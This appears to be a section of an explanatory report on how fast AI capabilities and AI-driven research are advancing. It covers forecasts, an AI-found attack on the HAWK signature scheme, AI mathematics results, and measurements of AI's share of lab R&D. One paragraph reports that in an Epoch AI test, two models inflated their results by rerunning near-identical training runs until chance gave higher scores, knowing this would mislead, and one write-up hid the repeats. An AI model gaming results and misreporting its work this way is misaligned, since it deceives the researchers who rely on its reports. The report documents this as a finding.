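These forecasts rely heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The group's earlier forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

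Forecasts of rapid progress in AI capabilities and of slow economic change can both be right. In the model above, if AI had the abilities of the extreme scenario but were used as rarely as in the modest one, it would do 10 percent of the economy's tasks instead of 30. The median respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent.

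High test scores can also exaggerate how much work AI can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The best models scored 65 percent on average, so a manager might still have to finish or redo much of their work.

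But the two kinds of forecast can't stay independent forever. If AI became better than top experts at virtually everything, including reorganising companies, many of the usual causes of delay would weaken. Hanson's advice to ignore technical details makes sense only if AI stays well short of that level.

### Effects that need few users

National productivity rises only when many firms change how they work, but some results, such as proving a theorem or breaking a code, require just one user. Everyone else can then use the answer without repeating the work.

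HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message, was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find it. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Cutting a scheme from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

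HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it yet. If banks and browsers had already relied on it, they might have needed years to replace it, while an attacker could have acted at once. Slow adoption can therefore make such discoveries more dangerous.

Mathematics has changed just as abruptly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

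Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof eight days later. It also released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Many other results had relied on that hypothesis and lost their support as soon as it was refuted, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This happened without any firm having to buy anything or retrain its staff, though practical uses of the new mathematics may still take decades.

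### AI research inside AI companies

AI companies are the first users of their own models. They can try a new model before selling it, their staff already know how to use it, and most of their work is on computers. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks therefore doesn't delay the use of AI in AI research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this use. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the research and development but did none of it fully autonomously.

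Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. One Claude model investigated how people did each type of task, and another rated how much of it AI had automated. Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, so the rapid rise is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

OpenAI measured how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

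| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

More work by agents does not speed up research proportionally. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that agents at OpenAI now run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but the company has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says overall progress will probably be slower than these measures suggest, because research has many bottlenecks. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by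 March 2028.

AI is much weaker at carrying out a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave each 3,000 hours on AI chips, and blocked internet access.

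Neither method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15 percent after adjusting for this, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would be misleading. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. A researcher would therefore have to check everything such an agent reports.

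Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not fully match it. They therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. However, Epoch AI tested only one invention, and it describes recent progress as exceptionally fast.

This result is compatible with METR's estimate that AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic. Researchers there can choose the ideas, hand the coding and experiments to AI, and discard bad results, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to do everything themselves. The successes in cryptography and mathematics were also easier to verify than much AI research, because a person or a computer can check a proof line by line, while a new training method may score well in one run by luck.
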